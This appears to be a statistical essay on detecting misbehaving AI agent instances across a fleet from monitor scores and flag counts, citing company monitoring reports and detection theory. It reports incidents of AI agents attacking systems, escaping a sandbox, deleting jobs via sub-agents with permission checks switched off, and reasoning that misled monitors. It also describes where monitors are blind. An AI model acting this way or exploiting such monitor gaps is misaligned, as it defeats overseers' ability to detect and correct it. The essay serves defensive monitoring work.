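A monitor that gives each session a score provides more information than one that only flags it, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows how much. Let L(s) be the probability of score s in a misbehaving session divided by its probability in a benign one. In a fleet where a fraction e of sessions misbehave, the likelihood ratio for a single session is

(1 − e) + e L(s) = 1 + e(L(s) − 1).

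The ratio for the whole fleet is the product of these terms, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x, so the logarithm of the fleet's ratio is approximately e times the sum of (L(s) − 1) over all sessions. When misbehaviour is rare, the best statistic is therefore the sum of the per-session likelihood ratios.

In a benign session, L(s) − 1 has mean zero, and its variance is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two score distributions:

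χ² = Σ p₁(s)² / p₀(s) − 1

Here p₁ is the distribution of scores in misbehaving sessions and p₀ the distribution in benign ones. For continuous scores, an integral replaces the sum. Misbehaviour raises the average of L(s) − 1 from zero to eχ², and the earlier argument about excess and noise gives

N = (z_size + z_power)² / (e² χ²).

A flag is a score with only two values, and its chi-squared divergence is (t − f)²/[f(1 − f)]. Substituting this gives the first formula. The divergence therefore measures how much each session contributes, and comparing its value for scores and flags shows how much of that contribution is lost by thresholding the scores.

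Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and misbehaving sessions have the same spread around a mean of 2. Then L(s) = exp(2s − 2) and χ² = exp(4) − 1 = 53.6. A threshold of 3.09 flags 1 benign session in 1,000 but only 13.8% of misbehaving sessions. The flag's divergence is 18.7, about 35% of the 53.6 for the full scores. Detecting misbehaviour that occurs in 2 of every 10,000 sessions therefore takes 4.7 million sessions using scores and 13.4 million using only flags. The best threshold, near 3.35, raises the flag's divergence only to 19.2.

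Most of the loss comes from treating all flagged sessions alike. A score of 3.1 is 67 times as likely in a misbehaving session as in a benign one, and a score of 5 is about 3,000 times as likely, but each counts as one flag. An operator who keeps the scores of only the flagged sessions retains 44.4 of the 53.6. Cutting the score at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 gives four severity levels, which retain 36.6, still clearly more than a flag does.

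The sum of likelihood ratios gives the largest weights to extreme scores, where the operator has the least data. A benign score above 5 occurs about three times in ten million sessions, so the weight of 3,000 would be mostly extrapolation, and a few odd but harmless sessions could trigger the alarm. Capping the weights protects against this but reduces the test's power somewhat.

### Good rankings and poor alarms

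Published results often describe a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a random misbehaving session scores higher than a random benign one. In the normal example, the monitor has a high AUROC of 0.92 but misses 86% of misbehaving sessions at a baseline flag rate of 1 in 1,000.

Detection at strict thresholds can be much worse with real scores than with normally distributed ones. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes meant to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool result it had just read. Gao grouped ten attempts at each task into a case and set the threshold so that safe attempts would trigger an alarm in at most 5% of cases. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, the same as the normal example, but it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. With normal scores and independent attempts, a threshold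 that strict would catch about 29% of individual bad attempts.

The false-alarm rates were also unreliable. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Gao also shows that a low rate per check can become a high rate per task. If a monitor checks a benign task ten times, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the task has a 40% chance of at least one. The f in the sample-size formula is the false-alarm rate for a whole session, so keeping it at 1 in 1,000 with ten independent checks requires a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per check.

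### Decentralised detection

Networks of radar and other sensors can lose information in the same way. In *decentralised detection*, each sensor makes its own observation and sends a message of only a few bits to a central computer, which decides whether a target is present. A monitored session corresponds to a sensor, and a flag is a one-bit message.

Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, studied two detectors that each make a yes-or-no decision. If their observations are independent under each hypothesis, each detector should compare its own likelihood ratio with a threshold. But the best threshold for each detector depends on the other's threshold, and generally differs from the best threshold for a detector working alone.

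*Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1988) shows that a large group of sensors can use one common rule, which avoids having to choose thousands of thresholds jointly. If the sensors' observations are independent and identically distributed under each hypothesis, then in the limit of many sensors a common rule does not reduce the exponential rate at which errors fall. For a test of fixed size, the best common rule maximises the relative entropy of the messages, the quantity in the Chernoff–Stein lemma. When e is small, the relative entropy per session is about e²χ²/2, so maximising it amounts to choosing the threshold with the largest chi-squared divergence.

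This is a reason for an operator of identical instances to use one threshold across the fleet, and to choose it for the fleet-level test. In the normal example with e at 2 in 10,000, a session is more likely than not to be misbehaving only when its score is above 5.26. A threshold set there would produce few false flags but would discard most of the evidence that the fleet had changed. The best threshold for the fleet-level test is about 3.35, although nearly every flag at that threshold is false.

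### Zero alerts and the rule of three

Sometimes the monitor raises no alerts at all. If a fraction e of sessions misbehave, the chance of getting no true flags in N independent sessions is about exp(−N e t). This falls to 5% when N e t = ln 20, or about 3.0. Zero flags therefore give an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

e ≤ 3 / (N t).

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the rate were above this limit, at least one flag would appear more than 95% of the time. False positives do not weaken the limit, since they only make a count of zero less likely.

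OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published in March 2026, provides a real example. The company's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, the records of individual agent runs. It had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest. Taking N as 10 million, which is on the low side, the rule gives these limits for behaviour of the highest severity:

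| Sensitivity | Highest rate compatible with zero alerts | Expected cases in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 50% | 6 in 10 million | 6 |
| 10% | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 1% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |

More sessions lower the limit on the rate but not the number in the last column, which is 3/t whatever N is. A larger N therefore shouldn't reassure an operator who worries about a single catastrophic act, because each additional session is also another opportunity for such an act.

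The moderate alerts are harder to interpret because the count alone doesn't show how many were correct. If all 1,000 were correct and the monitor caught half of all such behaviour, the rate would be 2 in 10,000, the same as in Case A. If all were false positives, the rate could be zero.

### Independence and coverage

The limit assumes that the monitor has the same chance t of catching every misbehaving session. If a monitor catches half of the sessions of every kind of misbehaviour, zero alerts limit the expected number of cases to six. Another monitor could have the same average sensitivity of 50% by catching every instance of half the kinds and none of the rest. Zero alerts from that monitor put no limit on the number of cases of the kinds it misses, however long the fleet runs.

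Evidence of this second pattern comes from a later review, in which Anthropic replayed three incidents where its models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. New offline monitors caught two but missed the third, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Running the same monitors over another million transcripts with the same reasoning would not help much.

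Anthropic argued in April that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. Its supporting calculation depends on the assumption that the model decides independently at each opportunity. Even at the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, the chance of either none or at least two is about 63%. But that figure includes the 37% chance of no attack. Among models that attack at least once at this rate, 58% do so exactly once. A monitor with 50% sensitivity would catch at least one attack in only about 62% of the cases where any occurred.

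Coverage matters because N counts only the sessions that the monitor reads. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the system, mostly from custom or local setups. Even with coverage that high, 0.1% of 10 million sessions is 10,000, and the absence of alerts provides no direct evidence about them. If the operator reads a random sample instead, the upper limit on the number of cases in the full traffic is inversely proportional to the fraction sampled. Anthropic's April pipeline sampled 0.2% of some internal traffic. If a perfect monitor found nothing in such a sample, the result would be consistent with as many as 1,500 cases in the full traffic.

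Unmonitored sessions are often not a random sample. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Unusual setups like this can lack the normal restrictions as well as monitoring, so misbehaviour may be much more common in them than elsewhere.

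Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly objects to Anthropic's confidence that it would notice serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 evaluation runs, and the company discovered the resulting attacks only after events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective search. Anthropic has acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover evaluations, where it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

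The retrospective search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first stage selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The scan found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding four out of four supports a sensitivity of at least 47% at 95% confidence. At 47% sensitivity, finding no further cases is compatible with an expected six that the scan missed. Even this calculation assumes that undiscovered incidents are as easy to find as the known ones.

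### Can outsiders judge the sensitivity?

GovAI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little information for outsiders to assess how well their offline monitoring works. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript employees had independently reported. That reveals little about t if employees notice only the obvious cases. Anthropic reported how often monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it.

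GovAI's recommendations would supply most of what the rule of three needs. Companies would publish the fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, which determines N. They would also publish the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer and the fraction of those that the reviewer escalates. Multiplying these two fractions gives the sensitivity of the whole pipeline. GovAI also asks for the delay between an attack and its detection, since a session should not count towards N until its review is finished. Finally, it asks that synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the other figures mean little.

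Anthropic's figure of four out of five planted transcripts is the kind GovAI wants, though it comes from a very small sample. The same April document shows that the detection rate depends heavily on the attack. Anthropic's newer monitor flagged every transcript in one synthetic set. It flagged 32% on a hard benchmark that adds long stretches of harmless text before and after the attack, although Anthropic considers that test less like its real setup. It flagged almost none when tested against the best strategy a METR red-teamer devised. Zero alerts would limit the expected number of cases to three if the first of these results is closest to reality and to nine if the second is, but would set no limit if the third is.

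An OpenAI researcher partly answered the complaint about employee reports, arguing that a model would first have to devise an attack that evades the monitor, and that current models seem to reason openly enough for the monitor to notice them planning it. This is a fair reason to expect a high t against deliberate evasion, but it does not cover the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model's reasoning was readable and still misled the monitor.

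More recent publications add few usable numbers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model after failures that its evaluations had not captured, including one in which the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI then replayed a small set of past failures with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases it judged low in severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. The paper gives neither the number of sessions nor the share of replayed failures that the safeguards caught, so a reader cannot calculate a rate from these results.

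Google has published even less. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that a prototype monitor had analysed a million coding-agent tasks and escalated findings to people. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the flagged events "do not stem from adversarial intent". Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) mentioned work to improve the monitors' quality and coverage, again without figures. If the prototype had found no serious cases in its million tasks and had a sensitivity of 50%, the limit would be 6 per million tasks. But Google DeepMind did not say how many of the remaining flagged events were serious, so this limit may not apply.

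## A few misbehaving instances among many

The total number of flags is the best statistic when every session has the same chance of misbehaviour, because the instance labels then carry no information. But some misbehaviour occurs only on certain instances. One customer's instructions might reward an agent for skipping tests, or one task might give it access to a system that the rest of the fleet doesn't use. Flags then cluster on those instances, so a second flag on the same instance is much stronger evidence than a second flag on a different one. An operator who only adds up the flags ignores this evidence.

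### The likelihood ratio when only some instances are bad

Suppose each instance is bad with probability e, independently of the others. (In the previous section e was a share of sessions; here it is a share of instances.) A benign instance has λ₀ expected flags and a bad one has λ₁. For an instance with xᵢ flags, let

Lᵢ = exp(−(λ₁ − λ₀)) × (λ₁/λ₀)^xᵢ

This is the likelihood ratio of bad to benign for that instance alone. The operator doesn't know which it is, so under the alternative the count's probability is a weighted average, with weight 1 − e on benign and e on bad. Dividing by the null probability gives (1 − e) + e Lᵢ. The instances are independent, so the likelihood ratio for the fleet is the product of these terms:

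∏ [(1 − e) + e Lᵢ]

If e is 1, every instance is bad, and the product depends only on the total, as in Case A. If e is between 0 and 1, the added 1 − e makes the product also depend on how the total is divided among the instances.

If exactly one instance is bad and each is equally likely to be the culprit, the operator averages over the n possibilities. The benign instances cancel out of each one, which leaves the average of the Lᵢ:

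(1/n) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

In Case B, Lᵢ is exp(−9.9) × 100^xᵢ, which is about 0.005 for one flag and about 500,000 for five. Suppose five instances in a fleet have one flag each. If all five flags were on one of those instances instead, the fleet's total would be the same, but the five instances' contribution to the sum of the Lᵢ would rise from 0.03 to 500,000. Dividing the sum by 10,000 then gives a likelihood ratio of about 50 to 1 in favour of Case B, compared with about 100 to 1 against it in a typical healthy fleet.

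### Case B under both tests

The fleet total in Case B has a mean of about 1,010, and the pooled test raises an alarm at 1,075. The test detects the bad instance 2.2% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The bad instance adds only 9.9 flags to a total whose standard deviation is 32, so the pooled test would need about 1,020 days of data, or 2.8 years, to detect it 80% of the time.

The per-instance test raises an alarm when any instance has at least five flags. The misbehaving instance produces ten flags on average and reaches five with probability 97%. The likelihood-ratio test of size 1% would have a power of about 97.5%, so the per-instance test is almost as powerful as any test of that size can be. In Case A, the per-instance test had a power of only 0.12%.

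Fleet size affects the per-instance test much less than the pooled test. With a million instances instead of 10,000, the per-instance test's Bonferroni cutoff rises from five flags to six, and its power to detect one bad instance falls from 97% to 93%. The pooled test's power falls to about 1.1%, barely above its false-positive rate.

### How many bad instances make pooling better

Between these extremes, k instances misbehave, and each is expected to produce a certain number of excess flags. The table gives the smallest k at which each test has at least 80% power. The last column is for a third rule, which raises an alarm when six or more instances have at least three flags each.

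| Excess flags per bad instance | Total count | Any instance with five flags | Six instances with three flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 205 | about 4,080 | 276 |
| 1 | 103 | 296 | 63 |
| 1.5 | 69 | 68 | 29 |
| 2 | 52 | 26 | 17 |
| 3 | 35 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 21 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 6 |

The total and the separate tests require the same number of bad instances when each bad instance adds about 1.5 excess flags. The total needs roughly 100 excess flags, from any mix of instances, so doubling the excess per instance halves the number of bad instances required. For the separate tests, doubling the excess from one flag to two raises a bad instance's chance of reaching five flags from 0.5% to 6.2%, so the number of bad instances required falls by a factor of 11.

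Near the crossover, neither the fleet total nor separate tests of each instance are a good choice. An alternative is to count the instances with three or more flags and raise an alarm if there are at least six. A healthy fleet has 1.5 such instances on average, and it has six or more about 0.5% of the time. If 100 instances are bad and each has one excess flag, this rule detects them about 98% of the time, compared with 78% for the total and 42% for the separate tests.

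The likelihood ratio explains the difference. With e at 1% and one excess flag per bad instance, an instance with two flags adds about 10 times as much to the logarithm of the ratio as an instance with one, while one with three adds 49 times as much and one with four adds 110 times as much. The total gives these instances weights of only 2, 3 and 4, and the five-flag rule gives them none. Counting the instances with three or more flags roughly approximates the right weighting.

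Counting flags per instance also helps locate the problem. In the same example, about 11 or 12 instances will have three or more flags, and about 10 of those will be bad. Stopping these instances removes a tenth of the misbehaviour, whereas stopping the instances with the most flags in Case A achieved almost nothing.

### Rules for combining p-values

Choosing among rules like these is an old problem in statistics. Each instance's record gives a p-value, and the operator has to turn 10,000 p-values into one decision, the same task researchers face when they combine the results of separate experiments.

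- **Fisher's method** adds the logarithms of the p-values. It appeared in 1932.
- **Stouffer's method** converts each p-value to the normal score with the same tail probability, adds the scores and divides by the square root of their number.
- **The minimum p-value**, which Tippett proposed in 1931, uses only the most extreme result and corrects for the number of tries. With equal baselines, it is the per-instance test.
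- **Wilkinson's rule** of 1951 asks whether at least some fixed number of the tests are significant. The rule of six instances with three flags is an example.

*Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (Cousins, 2007) attributes the long list of methods for combining p-values to the question being "ill-posed". The p-values alone do not determine the best method, because it depends on the alternative hypothesis.

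Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, proved that no single method of combining p-values is optimal in general. Birnbaum required only that if a set of p-values raises an alarm, any set that is at least as low in every position must raise one too. As Cousins recounts, Birnbaum concluded that no further reasonable criterion could narrow the choice. Every rule that meets the requirement is the best one against some alternative.

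Birnbaum also distinguished two kinds of alternative hypothesis. In the first, all the tests depart from the null in the same way, as in Case A. In the second, one or more tests depart from the null, possibly in different ways. This second kind includes Case B.

*Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited* (2009) points out that some of the combinations the theorem allows are optimal only for very unrealistic alternatives. An operator should therefore check whether the pattern of misbehaviour a rule is best against is plausible.

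Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, answer the first part of that question by rewriting each method as a likelihood-ratio test. Stouffer's method is most powerful when every measurement is normal and all the means shift by the same amount. Fisher's method is most powerful when the p-values have a density proportional to p^(a−1), with a between 0 and 1, which makes very small values more likely.

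The best way to combine the instances' p-values depends on the form of the data as well as the kind of misbehaviour. If the operator recorded the time until each instance's first flag instead of counting flags, a rise in the flag rate across all instances would shorten those times. According to Heard and Rubin-Delanchy's results, the best method would then be one associated with Karl Pearson, which adds the logarithms of 1 − p.

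Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are much more critical of the minimum p-value. They find an alternative for which it is exactly optimal, but that alternative requires the other p-values to be drawn from the range above the smallest one, which makes the tests dependent in an odd way. They conclude that the method is "very difficult to justify in practice". In one of their two sets of simulations, where the alternative made the test statistics smaller than expected, the minimum p-value could hardly distinguish the null from the alternative.

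That verdict on the minimum p-value is too harsh for a fleet. Every test in those simulations departed from the null, as in Case A, where the minimum p-value is a terrible choice. In Case B, the optimal statistic is the average of the Lᵢ, but one very large term usually dominates that average, so the minimum p-value comes within half a percentage point of the best possible power.

Most of this theory also assumes continuous p-values, but p-values from counts are discrete. An instance with no flags has a p-value of 1, so its Stouffer score is infinite. Fisher's method still works, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, but in the running example it is nearly the same as using the total number of flags, because it gives two flags 2.3 times the weight of one, three flags 3.7 times and four flags 5.3 times. Its power against Case B is only about 3%.

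One remedy is to randomise the p-values. For an instance with x flags, the operator draws the p-value uniformly between the probability of more than x flags and the probability of x or more, both computed under the null. These randomised p-values are exactly uniform under the null. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (2020) uses both randomised and ordinary p-values in its analysis of counts.

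### Higher criticism

The rule of six instances with three flags worked well because three happened to be a good cutoff. An operator who doesn't know how strong the misbehaviour is could try several cutoffs and keep the most striking result.

The idea goes back to John Tukey's class notes of 1976. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell the story Tukey used. A young psychologist runs 250 tests, finds 11 significant at the 5% level, and is proud of them until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the number of significant results itself, with the score

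HC(α) = √n × (fraction of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

The psychologist's score is −0.43, and Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would be worth noticing. Donoho and Jin's *higher criticism* statistic is the largest value of the score over a range of α, typically from 0 to one half.

With flag counts, each α corresponds to a minimum number of flags. For each minimum, the table shows how many standard deviations each pattern of misbehaviour would add, on average, to the number of instances that reach it.

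| Statistic | Case A | 100 bad instances, one excess flag each | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Instances with at least one flag | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Instances with at least two | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Instances with at least three | 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

Higher criticism detects the 8.0 in the middle column without the operator having to specify where to look. In Case A, its best score is about the same as the total's, but the operator has to set a higher cutoff for higher criticism because it takes the best of several scores.

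In a healthy fleet, the score for the smallest p-value exceeds a large value t with probability of about 1/t², so enormous scores occasionally occur by chance. Donoho and Jin therefore also define a modified statistic that ignores p-values below 1/n. Their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), reports simulated cutoffs for a 1% false-alarm rate and 5,000 to 25,000 tests. The cutoff is about 4 for the modified statistic and about 10 for the original. These figures are for continuous p-values, so an operator with counts should simulate a healthy fleet to find its own cutoff.

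The modification makes the test worse at detecting Case B. In the running example, it discards the p-values of instances with more than three flags, which leaves a best score of 0.8. The original version keeps those p-values, and one instance with five flags would score about 36, so the original detects Case B about as well as the per-instance test does.

### The detection boundary

Ingster in the 1990s, and then Donoho and Jin, worked out when detection is possible at all. Their model uses normal measurements instead of counts. Each of n instances gives a measurement with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 0 if the instance is benign and μ if it is bad. Two numbers describe the alternative:

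- β sets how rare the bad instances are. Their share is n^(−β), so there are about n^(1−β) of them.
- r sets how strong the effect is, through μ = √(2r ln n).

The *detection boundary* is the smallest r at which a test can succeed for a given β:

- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, both error probabilities of the likelihood-ratio test go to zero as n grows. Below it, the two error probabilities of every test add up to 1 in the limit, which is no better than guessing.

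Both formulas come from asking where to set a threshold. Write the threshold as √(2q ln n) and ignore factors that grow only as powers of ln n. About n^(1−q) benign measurements exceed it, with a standard deviation of n^((1−q)/2). If the threshold is above μ, about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) bad ones exceed it too. The ratio of this excess to the noise is n raised to the power

(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

Detection is possible if some q makes this exponent positive. The exponent is largest at √q = 2√r, where it equals r − (β − 1/2), which gives the first formula. The best threshold is then 2μ, twice the typical value of a bad measurement. A bad measurement is unlikely to exceed this threshold, but a benign one is even less likely to.

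Once r exceeds 1/4, a threshold at 2μ would lie beyond √(2 ln n), where a healthy fleet has practically no measurements. Raising the threshold past that point doesn't help, so the best choice is q = 1, which means checking only the largest measurement. The exponent becomes (1 − β) − (1 − √r)², and setting it to zero gives the second formula.

Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without using β or r. The likelihood-ratio test requires both and can fail if the operator gets them wrong. The maximum follows the second formula over the whole range of β, so it is optimal when β is at least 3/4 and weaker than necessary below that. A common alternative to Bonferroni, which controls the *false discovery rate* (the expected share of alarms that are false), has the same boundary as the maximum. Fisher's method fails for every β above 1/2 if μ is no more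 than √(2 ln n).

A β of 1/2 means √n bad instances, and a β of 3/4 means the fourth root of n. For a fleet of 10,000, the theory gives this guide:

- With more than about 100 bad instances, use a sum.
- With about 10 to 100, use higher criticism.
- With fewer than 10, use the maximum.

For a million instances, the dividing lines are 1,000 and about 32.

These numbers are asymptotic and can be inaccurate at n = 10,000. With exactly 100 bad instances, a test size of 1% and a target power of 80%, a test on the sum requires each bad measurement to shift by 3.2 standard deviations. A test on the maximum requires 2.6, and a test on the count of measurements above 3 requires about 1.9. The sum requires a smaller shift than such counts only when about 300 or more instances are bad, or about 200 in the running example.

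Higher criticism is also only modestly better than the maximum for much of its range. With 40 bad instances, the detection boundary is a shift of 1.36 for higher criticism and 1.58 for the maximum. With ten bad instances, it is 2.15 for both.

Donoho and Jin warn that the sample sizes required near the boundary can be enormous. In their example, β is 1/2 and r is 0.05, which is comfortably detectable in theory. The expected score at the best threshold is 1.64 with a million measurements and 2.29 with ten billion, still below 2.50, which is roughly the typical maximum score in a healthy sample. Further from the boundary, the method works well. In their simulations with 1,000 of a million measurements shifted by about two standard deviations each, the scores were clearly separated from those of healthy samples.

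Detection can also be possible when localisation isn't. Donoho and Jin mark a region of the diagram just above the boundary where a test can establish that some means are not zero, but those means cannot be estimated. An operator whose fleet falls in that region would know that it contains bad instances but couldn't reliably list them.

The extreme case, with exactly one affected unit at an unknown position, predates the rest of this theory. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, trace it to Dobrushin's work on radar, where a signal appears in one of n channels. Detection remains possible only if the signal's strength grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Cai and Wu extend the detection boundary to non-normal distributions and unequal effects, and find that higher criticism remains optimal under fairly mild conditions.

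### Bad instances that differ in strength

Donoho and Jin assume in their comparison that every bad instance has the same μ. Real instances have different users and tasks, so their rates of misbehaviour presumably vary, perhaps by a lot.

Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, show that the maximum is optimal for every β above 1/2 if the strengths come from a distribution with a tail at least as heavy as the normal distribution's and a regularity condition holds. A few of the bad instances will then be much worse than average, and those few are enough to trigger an alarm.

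In the running example, if 40 instances are bad and each has one expected excess flag, the five-flag rule detects them 20% of the time and the rule of six instances with three flags detects them 48% of the time. If the expected excess instead varies between bad instances according to an exponential distribution with a mean of one, the power of the five-flag rule rises to about 75%, slightly above the other rule's 72%. The total count has a power of about 14% in both cases.

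Li and Fithian also ran simulations with 50,000 measurements. When the strengths had exponential tails and β was above 1/2, the maximum and higher criticism had very similar power. The modified version of higher criticism did badly because it leaves out the smallest p-values, where most of the evidence was. When higher criticism beat the maximum, there were usually so many bad instances that a sum of squares was better than either. A hybrid of the maximum and the sum of squares did at least about as well as higher criticism at every level of sparsity.

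The maximum also makes an alarm easier for an operator to explain. One instance with too many flags triggered the alarm, and anyone can check that instance's record.

### When the expected counts are small

The normal model fits poorly when an instance has 0.1 expected flags. In *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, Arias-Castro and Wang study the same question for Poisson counts and find two regimes, depending on how the baseline counts compare with ln n.

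If every baseline is much larger than ln n, the normal theory applies unchanged. Higher criticism reaches the boundary for every β above 1/2, and the maximum reaches it for β above 3/4. For 10,000 instances, ln n is 9.2, and an instance in the running example would take 920 days to reach an expected count of 9.2 flags.

If every baseline is much smaller than ln n, the boundary has a different form. Arias-Castro and Wang write the bad instance's mean as

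λ₁ = λ₀^(1−γ) × (ln n)^γ

and prove that for β above 1/2, every test fails if γ is below β. If γ is above β, the Bonferroni test succeeds. In this regime separate tests are therefore enough for sparse misbehaviour, and higher criticism has no asymptotic advantage. For denser misbehaviour that only raises the counts, they prove that a sum of standardised counts reaches the boundary, and so does Fisher's method. When all the baselines are equal, the sum of standardised counts is equivalent to the total.

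The proofs assume a baseline of at least one expected flag per instance. The running example has a baseline of 0.1, so the proofs do not cover it until the fleet has run for 100 days.

Even then, "enough" holds only asymptotically. After 100 days, each benign instance has one expected flag. With 40 bad instances, β is 0.6 and the boundary is 9.2^0.6, or about 3.8 expected flags per bad instance. At that rate, a Bonferroni test of size 1% has a cutoff of ten flags and detects the 40 instances about 21% of the time. An alarm triggered when 13 or more instances have at least six flags each has a size slightly below 1% and a power of about 57%.

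Arias-Castro and Wang's simulations agree with this. They set the tests' false-positive rate at 5% and used 10,000 counts, with baselines that averaged 2, 20 or 200. Higher criticism clearly performed best with about 40 anomalies. With about six, the maximum and Bonferroni were best and higher criticism was somewhat weaker. Smaller baselines made detection harder in both settings. They also simulated a million counts with a baseline of 15, just above ln n. Higher criticism had more power for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and the maximum was clearly best above 3/4, as the theory predicts. The fit was worse near β = 1, where there are very few anomalies (about four among a million counts at β = 0.9).

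*Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* covers the case where the operator has no known baseline and compares two sets of counts, such as last month's flags and this month's. It too finds separate boundaries for low and high counts, and higher criticism is powerful above each.

For baselines below one, the most relevant result is in Kotekal, Chhor and Gao (2024), *Locally sharp goodness-of-fit testing in sup norm for high-dimensional counts*. For any set of positive baselines, they study how far at least one Poisson rate must depart from its baseline before a test can reliably detect the change. A test based on the largest deviation detects the smallest departure that any test can, up to a constant factor. For 10,000 instances with 0.1 expected flags each, their formula gives a departure of about 2.8 flags before multiplying by that constant. The five-flag rule reaches 80%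 power at 6.6 excess flags on a single instance, so the theory supports the general approach but is too loose to choose the cutoff.

### The dispersion test

All the tests so far require a known baseline flag rate. An operator can avoid this requirement by looking only at how a given total of flags is spread across instances. If all instances have the same flag rate, the probability of each possible spread does not depend on what that rate is.

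Let t be the total number of flags, and count the pairs of flags that share an instance:

C = Σ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1)/2

If t flags land at random on n equally likely instances, the expected number of pairs of flags on the same instance is t(t − 1)/(2n), and the variance is almost the same. With 1,000 flags and 10,000 instances, the expected number is about 50, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The *dispersion test* raises an alarm when there are too many such pairs.

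It is equivalent to comparing the variance of the counts with their mean, which are equal for a Poisson distribution. The usual form of the statistic is

D = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / x̄

where x̄ is the average count, t/n. For a given total, D rises in step with C, and its mean is n − 1.

In Case B the bad instance has about ten flags, which alone make 45 pairs. This raises the expected number of pairs in the fleet to about 100. A dispersion test of size 1%, with a cutoff near 70 pairs, then has a power of roughly 85%, compared with 97% for the five-flag rule and 2% for a test on the total. With 100 bad instances and one excess flag each, the dispersion test's power is well above 90%. In Case A its power is exactly 1%, because the flags are allocated among instances just as in a healthy fleet.

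Kotekal and colleagues describe a related test by Paninski that relies on the "birthday paradox", the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. Repeated observations in the same category can show that some categories are more likely than others, even when most categories have no observations. In the running example, most instances have no flags, but the 1,000 flags form about half a million pairs, any of which could come from the same instance.

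Arias-Castro and Wang analyse a similar statistic, Pearson's chi-squared, which uses the known baseline λ₀ in place of the observed average. With small counts, using the known baseline makes detection harder. They give the variance as 2n + n/λ₀ when all the baselines are equal, so the standard deviation in the running example is 346, compared with 141 when using the observed average. Most of the extra noise comes from random variation in the total, which dividing by the observed average removes. Case B shifts the known-baseline version by about 3 standard deviations and the dispersion statistic by about 7.

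An operator can run the dispersion test without knowing the monitor's false-positive rate, but the test assumes that this rate and the workload are the same for every benign instance. If some instances run more sessions than others, their flags will form too many pairs even when no instance is misbehaving.

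## Unequal workloads and errors shared across the fleet

In the running example, every benign instance has 0.1 expected flags in ten days, but real instances have different flag rates. An agent that maintains servers deletes files and changes permissions all day, so a monitor will flag it more often than an agent that drafts reports, even if both behave well. An operator who knows about such differences can correct for them, which often increases statistical power. An error in the expected flag rate that affects every instance is a worse problem, because a larger fleet does not average it out.

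### Weighting flags by where they occur

Let bᵢ be the expected number of flags on instance i when it is benign, and sᵢ the number that misbehaviour would add. The count xᵢ is then Poisson with mean bᵢ under the null and bᵢ + sᵢ under the alternative, and the likelihood ratio for the fleet is

exp(−Σ sᵢ) × ∏ (1 + sᵢ/bᵢ)^xᵢ

The first factor does not depend on the data. Taking the logarithm of the second shows that the most powerful test adds up

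W = Σ xᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ/bᵢ)

and raises an alarm when W is high. A flag counts for more on an instance where misbehaviour would add a lot compared with the baseline.

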